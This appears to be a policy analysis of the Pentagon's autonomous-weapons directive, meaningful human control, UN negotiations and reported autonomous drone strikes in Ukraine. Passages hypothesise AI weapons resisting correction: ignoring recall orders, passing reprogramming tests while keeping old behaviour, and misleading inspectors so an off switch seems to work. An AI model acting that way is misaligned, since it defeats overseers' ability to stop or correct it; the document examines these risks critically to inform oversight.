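The directive does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, and the phrase appears in neither version. Many people believe otherwise, including senior officers named in Allen's CSIS article, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. One of them, Colonel Marc Pelini, said in 2021 that existing policy required a human to authorise an engagement at some point. Pelini was responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, and the weapons that the directive exempts even from senior review include defences against sudden drone attacks.

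The department itself has repeated the claim. In June 2026 one of its officials told a reporter that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Critics of autonomous weapons have also misread the policy. Kahn notes that Human Rights Watch described the 2012 version as a moratorium, though it banned no type of weapon.

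The directive requires human judgement, which can come much earlier than the attack. The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. An officer who chooses the area, the time limit and the type of target may therefore have exercised all the judgement required before the weapon finds a target. This resembles mission command, but it is less than many advocates of "meaningful human control" want. However, putting a person in the loop would not guarantee much judgement, since people tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking (automation bias).

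### A loitering munition under review

Suppose the Army wants a munition that circles over enemy territory for up to 40 minutes, searches for one model of self-propelled howitzer inside a square with ten-kilometre sides, and dives on the first one it finds. An operator draws the square, sets the time limit and launches the munition. Israel's Harpy, a decades-old drone, works similarly. In its autonomous mode, it can loiter for up to nine hours, detect emissions that match its library of enemy radars, and attack their source.

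The directive covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, so it applies to the Army's munition. The operator has chosen a type of target but not a particular howitzer or battery, so the weapon is autonomous. Adding a data link that lets the operator call off the dive would make it operator-supervised. It would still need both senior reviews, because it is designed to attack enemy artillery and the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. If it could strike only after the operator had confirmed each howitzer, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt from those reviews.

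Before development, the three officials have to verify that the design allows for human judgement. In practice, this would include checking whether the operator will know enough about the area to decide if a launch is justified. The munition must also be able to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. When an enemy jams the link, breaking off is the only permitted option.

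The officials also check that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, such as a captured howitzer that friendly troops are now using. They examine how the design limits failures, the plans for testing and for meeting the department's ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review.

Before the Army can field the munition, testers must have assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need training and an interface they can understand. The Army also needs a completed legal review and a way to monitor changes in the munition's surroundings, data and use. If it later wants the munition to hunt supply trucks, the new targets would probably differ enough to require both reviews again.

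The directive gives no figure for how many mistakes officials should accept, but it makes one of the under secretaries responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. For example, the Army might launch 200 of these munitions, each of which passes five civilian lorries that look somewhat like the howitzer and has a 0.2 per cent chance of mistaking any one of them for it. The expected number of wrongful strikes is about 200 × 5 × 0.002 = 2. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 86 per cent. Halving the search area might halve both the number of lorries at risk and the number of howitzers found.

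### Failure and unintended engagement

A weapon fails, under the directive, if there is an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or if it cannot perform as intended or designed. The standard is therefore what its makers and users meant it to do. The named causes are:

- human error and faulty interaction between people and machines
- malfunctions, degraded communications and software coding errors
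- enemy cyber-attacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain
- jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy actions
- unanticipated situations on the battlefield

The directive's list of causes of failure includes people's mistakes, technical faults, enemy action and surprises on the battlefield, but not a system that resists correction. Suppose training had given a weapon's software a tendency to finish its mission even when an operator ordered it to stop. One could call this a malfunction, but the software would be working as training had shaped it. The behaviour could still count as a failure, because the list is explicitly incomplete and nobody intends a weapon to ignore its operator. But engineers who use the list to plan tests would have no prompt to look for it.

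The duty to prevent failures is narrower than the definition. Under the directive, developers minimise failure when they reduce the likelihood and harm of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and the weapon can still carry out its mission. Minimising failure does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. This is reasonable, since a weapon that never fired would be useless, but it means that loss of control matters only to the extent that it might lead to the wrong target.

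If the howitzer-hunting munition ignores a recall order and crashes in an empty field, it has failed without engaging anything. An alignment researcher would be alarmed that it ignored the order, but under the directive's explanation of minimising failure, this matters only as a sign that a future flight could hit the wrong thing. If the munition instead ignores the order and destroys the howitzer it was sent to find, it has hit a target that the operator intended at launch but no longer intended at impact. The directive does not specify which of these moments determines whether the engagement was intended.

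The directive now defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators" did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" such people or objects. Human Rights Watch worries that the change excludes indirect harm, for example when a strike damages infrastructure that civilians depend on. A defence official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition. The criticism is only partly convincing, because damage to infrastructure would still count if it exceeded the permitted level of collateral damage. Harm below that level would not count, but that was probably also true under the old wording.

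A more serious limitation is that people can intend the wrong target. According to NOTUS, early in the 2026 war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Whatever weapon they used, they hit the building they meant to hit. The clause on collateral damage might cover the deaths of people inside. But the basic test compares the strike with what commanders and operators intended, whether or not they had good reason to intend it.

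### Provisions that could catch resistance

Some other parts of the directive are closer to the concerns of alignment researchers. Testing must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that may appear only when parts of a system interact. The 2012 version attributed such behaviour to complex operational environments, but the 2023 version doesn't specify a cause, so it also covers behaviour that originates in the software. This requirement is probably the best basis in the directive for testing whether a weapon evades its operators.

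Testers must also confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI on new data. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and feedback on the state of the system. The department's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, require AI to be "governable", meaning that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

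These provisions matter because they cover correction and shutdown whatever the cause of the problem. A weapon that resisted being switched off would plainly violate the governable principle. The provisions' weakness is in the testing they require. The reprogramming requirement concerns speed, which is the right focus if software is passive while engineers change it. A test of speed would not detect a system that accepted new programming during the test but kept its old behaviour in other conditions. The provisions also do not require tests in which shutdown would prevent the system from finishing its task, where resistance would be most likely.

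The directive does require one desirable kind of resistance. Weapons have to "resist interference by unauthorized parties", so a weapon needs to accept a stop command from its own operator and reject the same command from an enemy. This normally depends on checking where the command came from. If an enemy has blocked or corrupted that check, a weapon that ignores its real operator may be following its security rules correctly.

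### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) used the phrase "loss of control", but the 2023 version does not. The table shows this and several other changes.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
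| Danger from outsiders | "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start selecting its own targets | No specific rule |
| Supervised defence without senior review | Only for bases and platforms with people present | Also for uncrewed vehicles, and with weapons located elsewhere |

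Some of the changes make the policy stricter. Scharre concludes from the limits on time and area that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon unbounded in either. Other changes loosen it. He considers "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". He also notes that people at the site of a supervised weapon could once have shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned, whereas the 2023 version allows its supervisors to be elsewhere, relying on a communications link that might fail at the same time as the weapon.

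The 2012 directive used "loss of control" in two forms. Three passages, two of them in the main policy section, refer to control passing to unauthorised parties, as when an enemy hijacks a drone. Eight passages in the enclosures, which deal with testing, reviews and responsibilities, refer to loss of control of the system without naming anyone who gains it. Read literally, these eight cover a weapon that nobody controls, which is much closer to what AI researchers fear. They may be shorthand for the first form, since one of them refers back to the policy section, where the longer phrase appears, and the drafters were probably thinking of hackers and malfunctions. Even so, the shorter phrase gave reviewers a reason to ask whether a weapon could escape everyone's control, and the current text has no direct equivalent.

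The new reference to interference is broader in one respect, because an enemy can feed a weapon false signals or stop it from working without controlling it. But the phrase does not apply to a system that departs from its instructions by itself, because no one has interfered with it. That case now comes under the general definition of failure.

In January 2023, an unnamed official told Human Rights Watch and other groups that the department had removed the word "control" for "technical accuracy", and because people had asked what it meant and how it differed from judgement. The official thought it cleaner to focus on judgement. This makes some sense for the rules on human involvement, but the deleted phrases were about the security and reliability of a machine, where readers were unlikely to confuse control with human judgement. Human Rights Watch adds that the United States had repeatedly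 objected to the word in international talks, which may be part of the reason. The department did not remove it everywhere. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous only if "operator control is retained" over the selection of targets.

There seems to be no public explanation for dropping the rule on lost communications, which required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform be incapable of choosing new targets when its link failed. Scharre's commentary, which covers only the changes he found most significant, does not discuss it. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy at the time, called the revisions "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and attributed their timing to a rule that directives must be reissued, updated or cancelled every ten years, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons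 System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), cites advances in technology and changes in the department and the security environment, and describes the core of the directive as unchanged.

Perhaps the drafters thought the rule had become redundant. A drone that is meant to start choosing its own targets when the enemy jams it has an autonomous mode, so it now needs the senior reviews. But the new test depends on whether anyone intends the weapon to behave that way, so it does not by itself catch a drone that does so by accident. The old rule required engineers to prevent that behaviour, whereas now they would have to find the problem through ordinary testing. The case matters because jamming is common in war, and operators are least able to stop a weapon that has lost its link.

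### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, platforms without weapons, mines or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The last exclusion was added in 2023. The patrol drone that lost its link while watching a bridge falls outside the policy because it carried no weapon. An AI agent that went outside its assigned tasks on a Pentagon computer network would also be excluded, either as a cyber capability or as a system that is not a weapon, depending on what it did there. Such systems may fall under other policies, but they do not have to go through the senior reviews for autonomous weapons.

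Software that chooses targets for other machines to attack is harder to classify. The directive takes the term "weapon system" from the DoD Dictionary rather than defining it. A program that aims a missile is arguably part of the weapon, but the argument is weaker for a program that gathers intelligence from hundreds of sources and recommends targets to many different units. Just Security finds it similarly unclear where AI agents that would plan and carry out actions in several steps belong in the Pentagon's categories.

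Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a broader definition in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. They would count any "agent" as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator once someone has activated it. The agent could be inside a munition or be the software that commands munitions. Their argument has three steps:

1. The directive already defines autonomy by function, that is, by whether an operator has to intervene in selecting and engaging targets.
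2. Software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike can perform that function, and will soon do so without an operator.
3. The definition should therefore cover such software, wherever it runs.

Bondar and Mande's main evidence for the importance of this software comes from Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. The Ukrainian system Delta brings together data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports, and helps units to coordinate their aircraft. Under the current practice of classifying individual drones, a review could approve each one as semi-autonomous because something outside it had selected the target. If that something was a program, no human would have chosen the target, yet no single drone would look autonomous. (A careful reviewer could object that the directive requires an operator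 to select the target, and defines an operator as a person.)

The proposal would close this gap, but its scope is unclear. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. This could include software that orders ammunition or plans a convoy's route, though neither task involves selecting a target. The narrower test of selecting and engaging targets is better, but it would exclude much of today's targeting software. A program whose recommendations need a human decision does not engage anything without further intervention, even if a commander approves them in seconds. Bondar and Mande want to field such systems faster, yet a broader definition would send more software through the senior reviews.

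### The 2026 order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also requires all AI in the national security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed".

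This definition brings back the idea of control that the department had played down in 2023. It is close to the U.S. Marine Corps' view of control as feedback, but adds the power to act on that feedback. It also indirectly covers resistance, because people who cannot get a system to accept correction cannot correct it. It applies to AI in general, including the unarmed and non-weapon systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Steerability goes further. It means being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives, which is roughly what alignment researchers try to do. Both definitions are short, however, and the memorandum leaves the methods of testing to later guidance. The memorandum also covers nontechnical issues, such as preventing vendors from disabling AI that troops depend on.

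It is uncertain how much of this will reach the directive. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thought 90 days would be enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reports that he and Horowitz both saw more continuity than the memorandum's rhetoric suggested. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December there was still no public sign of a revised directive. When the department changes the directive, the law requires it to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days and give its reasons. This requirement did not exist when the department dropped the rule on lost communications.

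The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting parts of the policy into law. Its draft defence bill, completed on 10 June, keeps the undefined phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds more specific requirements. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to allow human operators to supervise them, and include ways to intervene or terminate and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They would also have to keep records of how they selected targets. The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.

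A less prominent part of the bill, which would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, may do more to reveal a loss of control. The munition that did not respond to its recall order and crashed in a field would belong there, even though it hit nothing. The bill would also give the Pentagon's operational testing office more to check, in a year when the department has proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Price (2026) reports in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October.

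The Pentagon is also reorganising its forces to use more of these weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo dated 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching initial operational capability. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress passes no legislation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

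The plan would give the command some powers that normally belong to the armed services. Under Directive 3000.09, the services develop autonomous weapons and submit them for review, while combatant commanders use them in line with their testing and approval. The new command might do both. That could help it correct faults quickly, because the people who see them would work alongside those who can fix them. The same headquarters would also be responsible for both proposing a weapon and reporting what goes wrong with it.

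## Meaningful human control in the debate on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon requires human judgement over the use of force, but many of the governments and campaigners who want a treaty on autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from Article 36, a small British campaign group named after a 1977 treaty provision that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. British ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. In April 2013 the group urged them to explain what that meant and to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks.

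In a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argue that most people would reject a machine that applies force with no human control. Most would also hesitate to say that someone is in control if they press a fire button whenever a computer gives the signal, without understanding the situation. The word "meaningful" excludes this second case. Article 36 preferred it to "appropriate", the Pentagon's word, because it wanted a general principle rather than a standard that varies with context. For Roff and Moyes, control requires predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and someone who is accountable for the result.

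### From campaign phrase to UN talks

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first discussed autonomous weapons at an informal meeting in May 2014. The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on, probably in part because governments that agreed on little else could each interpret it to fit their own policy. A group of governmental experts took over the subject in 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. The principles require humans to retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They do not mention meaningful human control. The group works by consensus, so any one state can block a term.

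People also want control for different reasons. Many lawyers argue that the rules on sparing civilians are addressed to human beings, who have to apply them to the circumstances of each attack. Better sensors might resolve much of this legal concern. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a truly autonomous weapon did. Others think that leaving the decision to kill a person to an algorithm violates human dignity, however accurate the algorithm is.

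### Informed users, limited weapons or a controlled process

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who both also worked on the Pentagon's directive, proposed three components of meaningful human control in a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
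3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable in practice, and the operators have proper training.

All three can be in place before launch, and none requires that anyone be able to recall the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre thought this was right, since nobody can recall a bullet or an artillery shell either, and they warned against holding autonomous weapons to a standard that accepted weapons would fail. The comparison is weaker for a weapon that stays in the air for hours, because what its operator knew about the target at launch may no longer be true when it strikes, whereas a shell lands within a minute or so.

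The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) deals with that problem by limiting the weapon. In its 2021 position it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and for a ban on using autonomous weapons against human beings. It would restrict the remainder in four ways:

- **Targets**, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.
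- **Time, area and scale**, so that a person can still exercise judgement about a specific attack.
- **Situations**, for example only places where there are no civilians.
- **Supervision**, so that a person can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

The limits on time and area work by making the user's knowledge less likely to go out of date during the attack. Suppose an officer confirms that an area is free of civilian vehicles and then launches a weapon. If such vehicles arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour, the chance that at least one enters an area *A* within a time *T* is 1 − e^(−*rAT*). With *r* at 0.01, the chance is 63 per cent for a weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for an hour, and about 5 per cent for one that searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour. The same judgement by the officer will therefore probably be out of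 date before the larger search ends, but not before the smaller one does.

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied how air forces choose and strike targets, thinks that control is distributed across the targeting process and that looking at one operator and one weapon is therefore a mistake. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) she follows the process that NATO uses. A commander sets objectives, and specialists then develop targets, match weapons to them and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander approves and assigns the mission, a crew carries it out, and analysts assess the result. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb on coordinates that others have chosen, perhaps through cloud, may be unable to see the target or check the estimate of civilian harm. If control required the person who releases the weapon to understand and decide everything, much of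 ordinary air warfare would lack it.

Her description of air operations is convincing, and it shows why putting a person at the last step does little to guarantee control. But her account also makes it harder to tell when control is missing. A headquarters can cite six stages and dozens of staff as evidence of control, even if each person assumed that someone else had checked whether the building was a school.

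### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define what this distributed activity has to achieve. Their 2018 paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* adapts a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people have the kind of control needed for responsibility if the process that led to their action responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these requirements into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control over a system, which can include people and organisations as well as machines.

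**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons, however many layers of software and hardware lie between the people and the effect. One good outcome is not enough, because the system must also be one that would have behaved differently if the facts had differed in a way that mattered to those people. Others must be able to demonstrate and verify this responsiveness.

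**Tracing** requires that the system's conduct lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, how its use may affect the world, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

A version of the munition that hunts howitzers could satisfy the tracking condition but not the tracing condition. In thousands of varied trials, this hypothetical version breaks off its dive whenever the gun's crew has surrendered or a civilian car comes too close, and a panel of experienced officers agrees with the outcome nearly every time. It therefore tracks the relevant reasons. The engineers know exactly how it behaves, but their employer has told them that they are writing software for a training simulator. The captain who launches it accepts responsibility for the strike, but the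 manual describes a simple radar-homing weapon, and she has no way to find out otherwise. Tracing fails because none of these people both understands the weapon and knows that they could be blamed for a death it causes.

Suppose instead that the captain has a cruder munition and an accurate manual. She knows that it will attack any howitzer, including one whose crew has surrendered or a museum piece outside a school, and that a court may hold her responsible. She launches it anyway. The tracing condition is met, but the tracking condition is not, because neither the surrender nor the school can change what the munition does. Tracking would still fail if the only howitzer in the area happened to be a lawful target, because the good result would be luck.

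This account explains better than the others why accountability cannot substitute for control. It also covers older weapons, because a soldier with a rifle can respond to reasons until the moment of firing, even though the rifle cannot. With a munition that loiters for hours, the human's part ends early, and the machine has to respond to reasons from then on.

Its weak point is the word "relevant", because the designer, the commander and the legislature may have conflicting reasons and the two conditions do not rank them. In later work on self-driving cars, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged reasons on a scale, from a driver's immediate intention to society's general aims. The scale helps to describe a conflict but does not settle it. The two conditions also do not mention an off switch. An order to stop counts as strong evidence of what the operator has reason to want, but a system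 could in principle track moral reasons well and still continue when it judged the order mistaken, and few alignment researchers would describe such a system as under control.

### Too vague, or the wrong word?

Critics have complained from the start that engineers can't tell from the word "meaningful" what to build. Supporters reply that the law of war already relies on open terms, since it requires commanders to take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" harm to civilians without quantifying either. Vague terms can therefore work, but these have decades of military practice and some court judgments behind them, and meaningful human control has neither. The ICRC's limits are a better reply, because an officer can check a time limit or a list of permitted targets. But limits this precise can lose support, as some states that accept the phrase "meaningful human control" would reject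 a ban on targeting people.

The United States has also objected to the word "control". Its 2018 white paper pointed out that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise almost no judgement, approving its recommendations by reflex. Automation can carry out a human judgement more faithfully than manual control can. For example, a guided missile may hit the chosen building when an unguided one would hit the house next door. On this view, what matters is whether the machine does what commanders and operators intend.

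The example of the reflexive operator is a good argument against "control" but not against "meaningful control", because Article 36 added the adjective to exclude such operators. The two sides still differ about what happens after launch. An operator can exercise excellent judgement when launching a weapon and have no influence over it an hour later. Requiring "control" at least raises the question of whether that is acceptable, which requiring "judgement" does not. Governments that want weapons to keep fighting when an enemy jams their communication links therefore have a practical reason to prefer "judgement".

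### China's definition of unacceptable weapons

China has approached the problem from the other end, by describing weapons that are out of control. A working paper that it submitted to the expert group in July 2022 divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons have five basic characteristics:

1. **Lethality**: a sufficient payload and the means to deliver it.
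2. **Autonomy**: no human intervention or control during the entire execution of the task.
3. **Impossibility of termination**: once the device has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate effect**: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution**: by interacting with its environment it learns autonomously and expands its functions and capabilities in a way that exceeds human expectations.

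Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they remain under human control, they comply with the law of war, and people can suspend them at any time.

On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. If so, a ban would restrict China very little, because few armies want a weapon that they cannot stop and that attacks regardless of target. A weapon that nobody can recall but that does not learn in the field would be neither unacceptable nor, strictly, acceptable. Many loitering munitions fall into this category when their communications link is jammed.

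Two of China's characteristics, impossibility of termination and evolution, nonetheless come closest to the fears of alignment researchers. Both describe the machine after people have handed over the task, whereas most Western definitions concentrate on what people knew or decided beforehand. But a munition with no radio receiver is impossible to terminate even though it resists nobody. Alignment researchers typically worry about a system that has an off switch and acts to prevent its use, for instance by misleading the people in charge of it. Such a system might pass every inspection for impossibility of termination, because the switch works whenever inspectors try it.

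In the Chinese working paper, a system evolves by interacting with its environment and gaining capabilities. But a model can also acquire an unwanted goal during training, before deployment, and keep that goal without learning anything further. Such a model would not have evolved in the paper's sense, though its behaviour might well exceed human expectations.

### The negotiating text and the Review Conference

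In 2023 the UN secretary-general called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The same year, the parties to the convention gave their expert group the more cautious task of formulating "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands, which chaired the group, circulated a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. The May 2025 version covers systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without intervention by a human operator. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This compromise combines the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control", and replaces "meaningful" with "context-appropriate", which is closer to the Pentagon's "appropriate".

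In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, reports in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that more than 70 states took that view a year later. But the report the experts adopted in September 2026 was heavily watered down, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account in a newsletter that favours a treaty.

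The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked its agenda the same day. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Delegates also argued over whether new rules would do more than clarify existing law.

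On Friday night the states that wanted a treaty made a series of concessions. Løvold reports that the text changed from a "protocol" to an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", and that the presumption was then dropped. At about two in the morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Drafting will continue until 2028, and the experts are to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), published by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

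States still have no agreed definition of human control over weapons, and any one of them can keep a definition out of the next draft. Governments that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

### The drones near Bakhmut

While diplomats argued about the wording, reports appeared that weapons had already chosen their own targets. On 10 June 2026, *New Scientist* published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

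By Kokhanovskyy's account, people chose an area and sent ten quadcopters to the front line, where the drones switched to an AI setting called "Terminator mode". The software then searched the area and attacked any target it found, so it determined what counted as a target, which person or vehicle to strike, and when. Nobody could correct it because the drones had no data link and sent back no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

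The evidence for the deaths is indirect. Human-piloted drones later flew over the area and found "a couple" of dead soldiers and, according to Futurism, one truck that the attack had hit. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. The news site InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian commander said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions. Kokhanovskyy's story is plausible, since he presumably knows what his industry has tested, but he also sells drones and is the only source for the story.

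If the account is accurate, the ICRC's position is the easiest to apply. The drones applied force to human beings, which the ICRC would forbid whatever the limits on area and time. Article 36's demand for control over "individual attacks" is harder to apply, because a commander could call the whole launch one attack, and people chose its place and time. Horowitz and Scharre's first component may well be met, since launching was a conscious decision. Their second depends on how sure the unit was that no civilians were in the area, which nobody has disclosed. Their third looks doubtful, because it requires testing before use and this use was the test. Ekelhof would want to know who had studied the area and approved the launch, and those details are missing too.

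A weapon that kills everything it detects in an area cannot respond when a person is wounded or surrenders, so the tracking condition is not met. The tracing condition might be met, because Kokhanovskyy, at least, seems to have understood exactly what the drones would do. It is unknown whether he or the commander also expected to be held responsible for it. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave behind no operator logs or video, which makes it easier to deny violations. Tracing requires only that a responsible person exists, not that an investigator can find that person, but without records a victim's family may never learn who was responsible.

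China's definition produces the oddest result, because on the cumulative reading it does not class the drones as unacceptable, even though their own promoter describes them as killing everything in sight. The drones were lethal, could not be recalled, and acted without human intervention once the search began. They also attacked whatever they found, at least inside the set area. But there is no sign that they learned anything in flight, which the cumulative reading also requires.

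### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *The New York Times* investigated the strike and published its findings on 24 August, drawing on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators who had examined wreckage. As Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings, an operator programs the drone to fly towards a specific place, such as a petrol station, and stored images of the terrain keep it on course. As it approaches, software picks the final target by recognising a type of object, in this case probably propane tanks.

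Investigators had reason to think no pilot was involved. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. The recovered drones contained small Nvidia computers. One was unencrypted, and experts said its code showed which kinds of objects the system had been trained to attack. *Times* reporters photographed such computers in two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The evidence for autonomy is much stronger than in the Bakhmut story, though it comes mostly from one side in the war.

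The software's decision was also narrower than "killer robot" suggests. People chose the petrol station, and the software was to choose the tank, which is close to choosing a point of impact on a target that a human had selected. The software never carried out that choice. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before it reached its target. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and scattered shrapnel. The immediate cause of the three deaths was therefore a navigation failure, in an attack that people had aimed at a place where civilians buy fuel.

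A rule that a human must select the target would hardly have helped, since a human had selected the station. The ICRC's limits, by contrast, would have ruled out this use of the drone, even though its software was looking for tanks and not for people. A petrol station is not military by nature, although it can become a lawful target if it supplies an army, and a working station in a city is likely to have civilians present. A live video link might also have mattered, because a pilot could have steered around the building or called off the attack on seeing people there, although a pilot who wanted to hit the station might have flown on.

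For Horowitz and Scharre, the operators may have had meaningful control. If they understood the drone and knew that civilians used the station, they had enough information to judge whether the attack was lawful, and they attacked anyway. Such control makes a lawful decision possible but does not guarantee one. Under the tracking condition, their control looks weaker, because the drone must respond to moral reasons and not only to what the operators wanted. A drone built to find propane tanks serves someone who wants a large explosion, but it would do the same thing whether or not a student was at the station.

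## Human approval without human control

The drones near Bakhmut reportedly chose and attacked their targets with nobody able to intervene. Most military AI only recommends a target, and a person with the authority to refuse decides whether to strike. But if that person would approve a wrong recommendation as readily as a right one, the recommendation in effect determines whether the strike happens.

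A reviewer can approve a recommendation without having real control over the decision for three reasons. They may have too little time to examine it. They may have too little information, for example if the file omits a crucial fact. Or they may have enough of both but accept the recommendation anyway because of automation bias. Each problem needs its own remedy. Extra reviewers relieve a shortage of time, but they achieve little if they all read the same outdated file.

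### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

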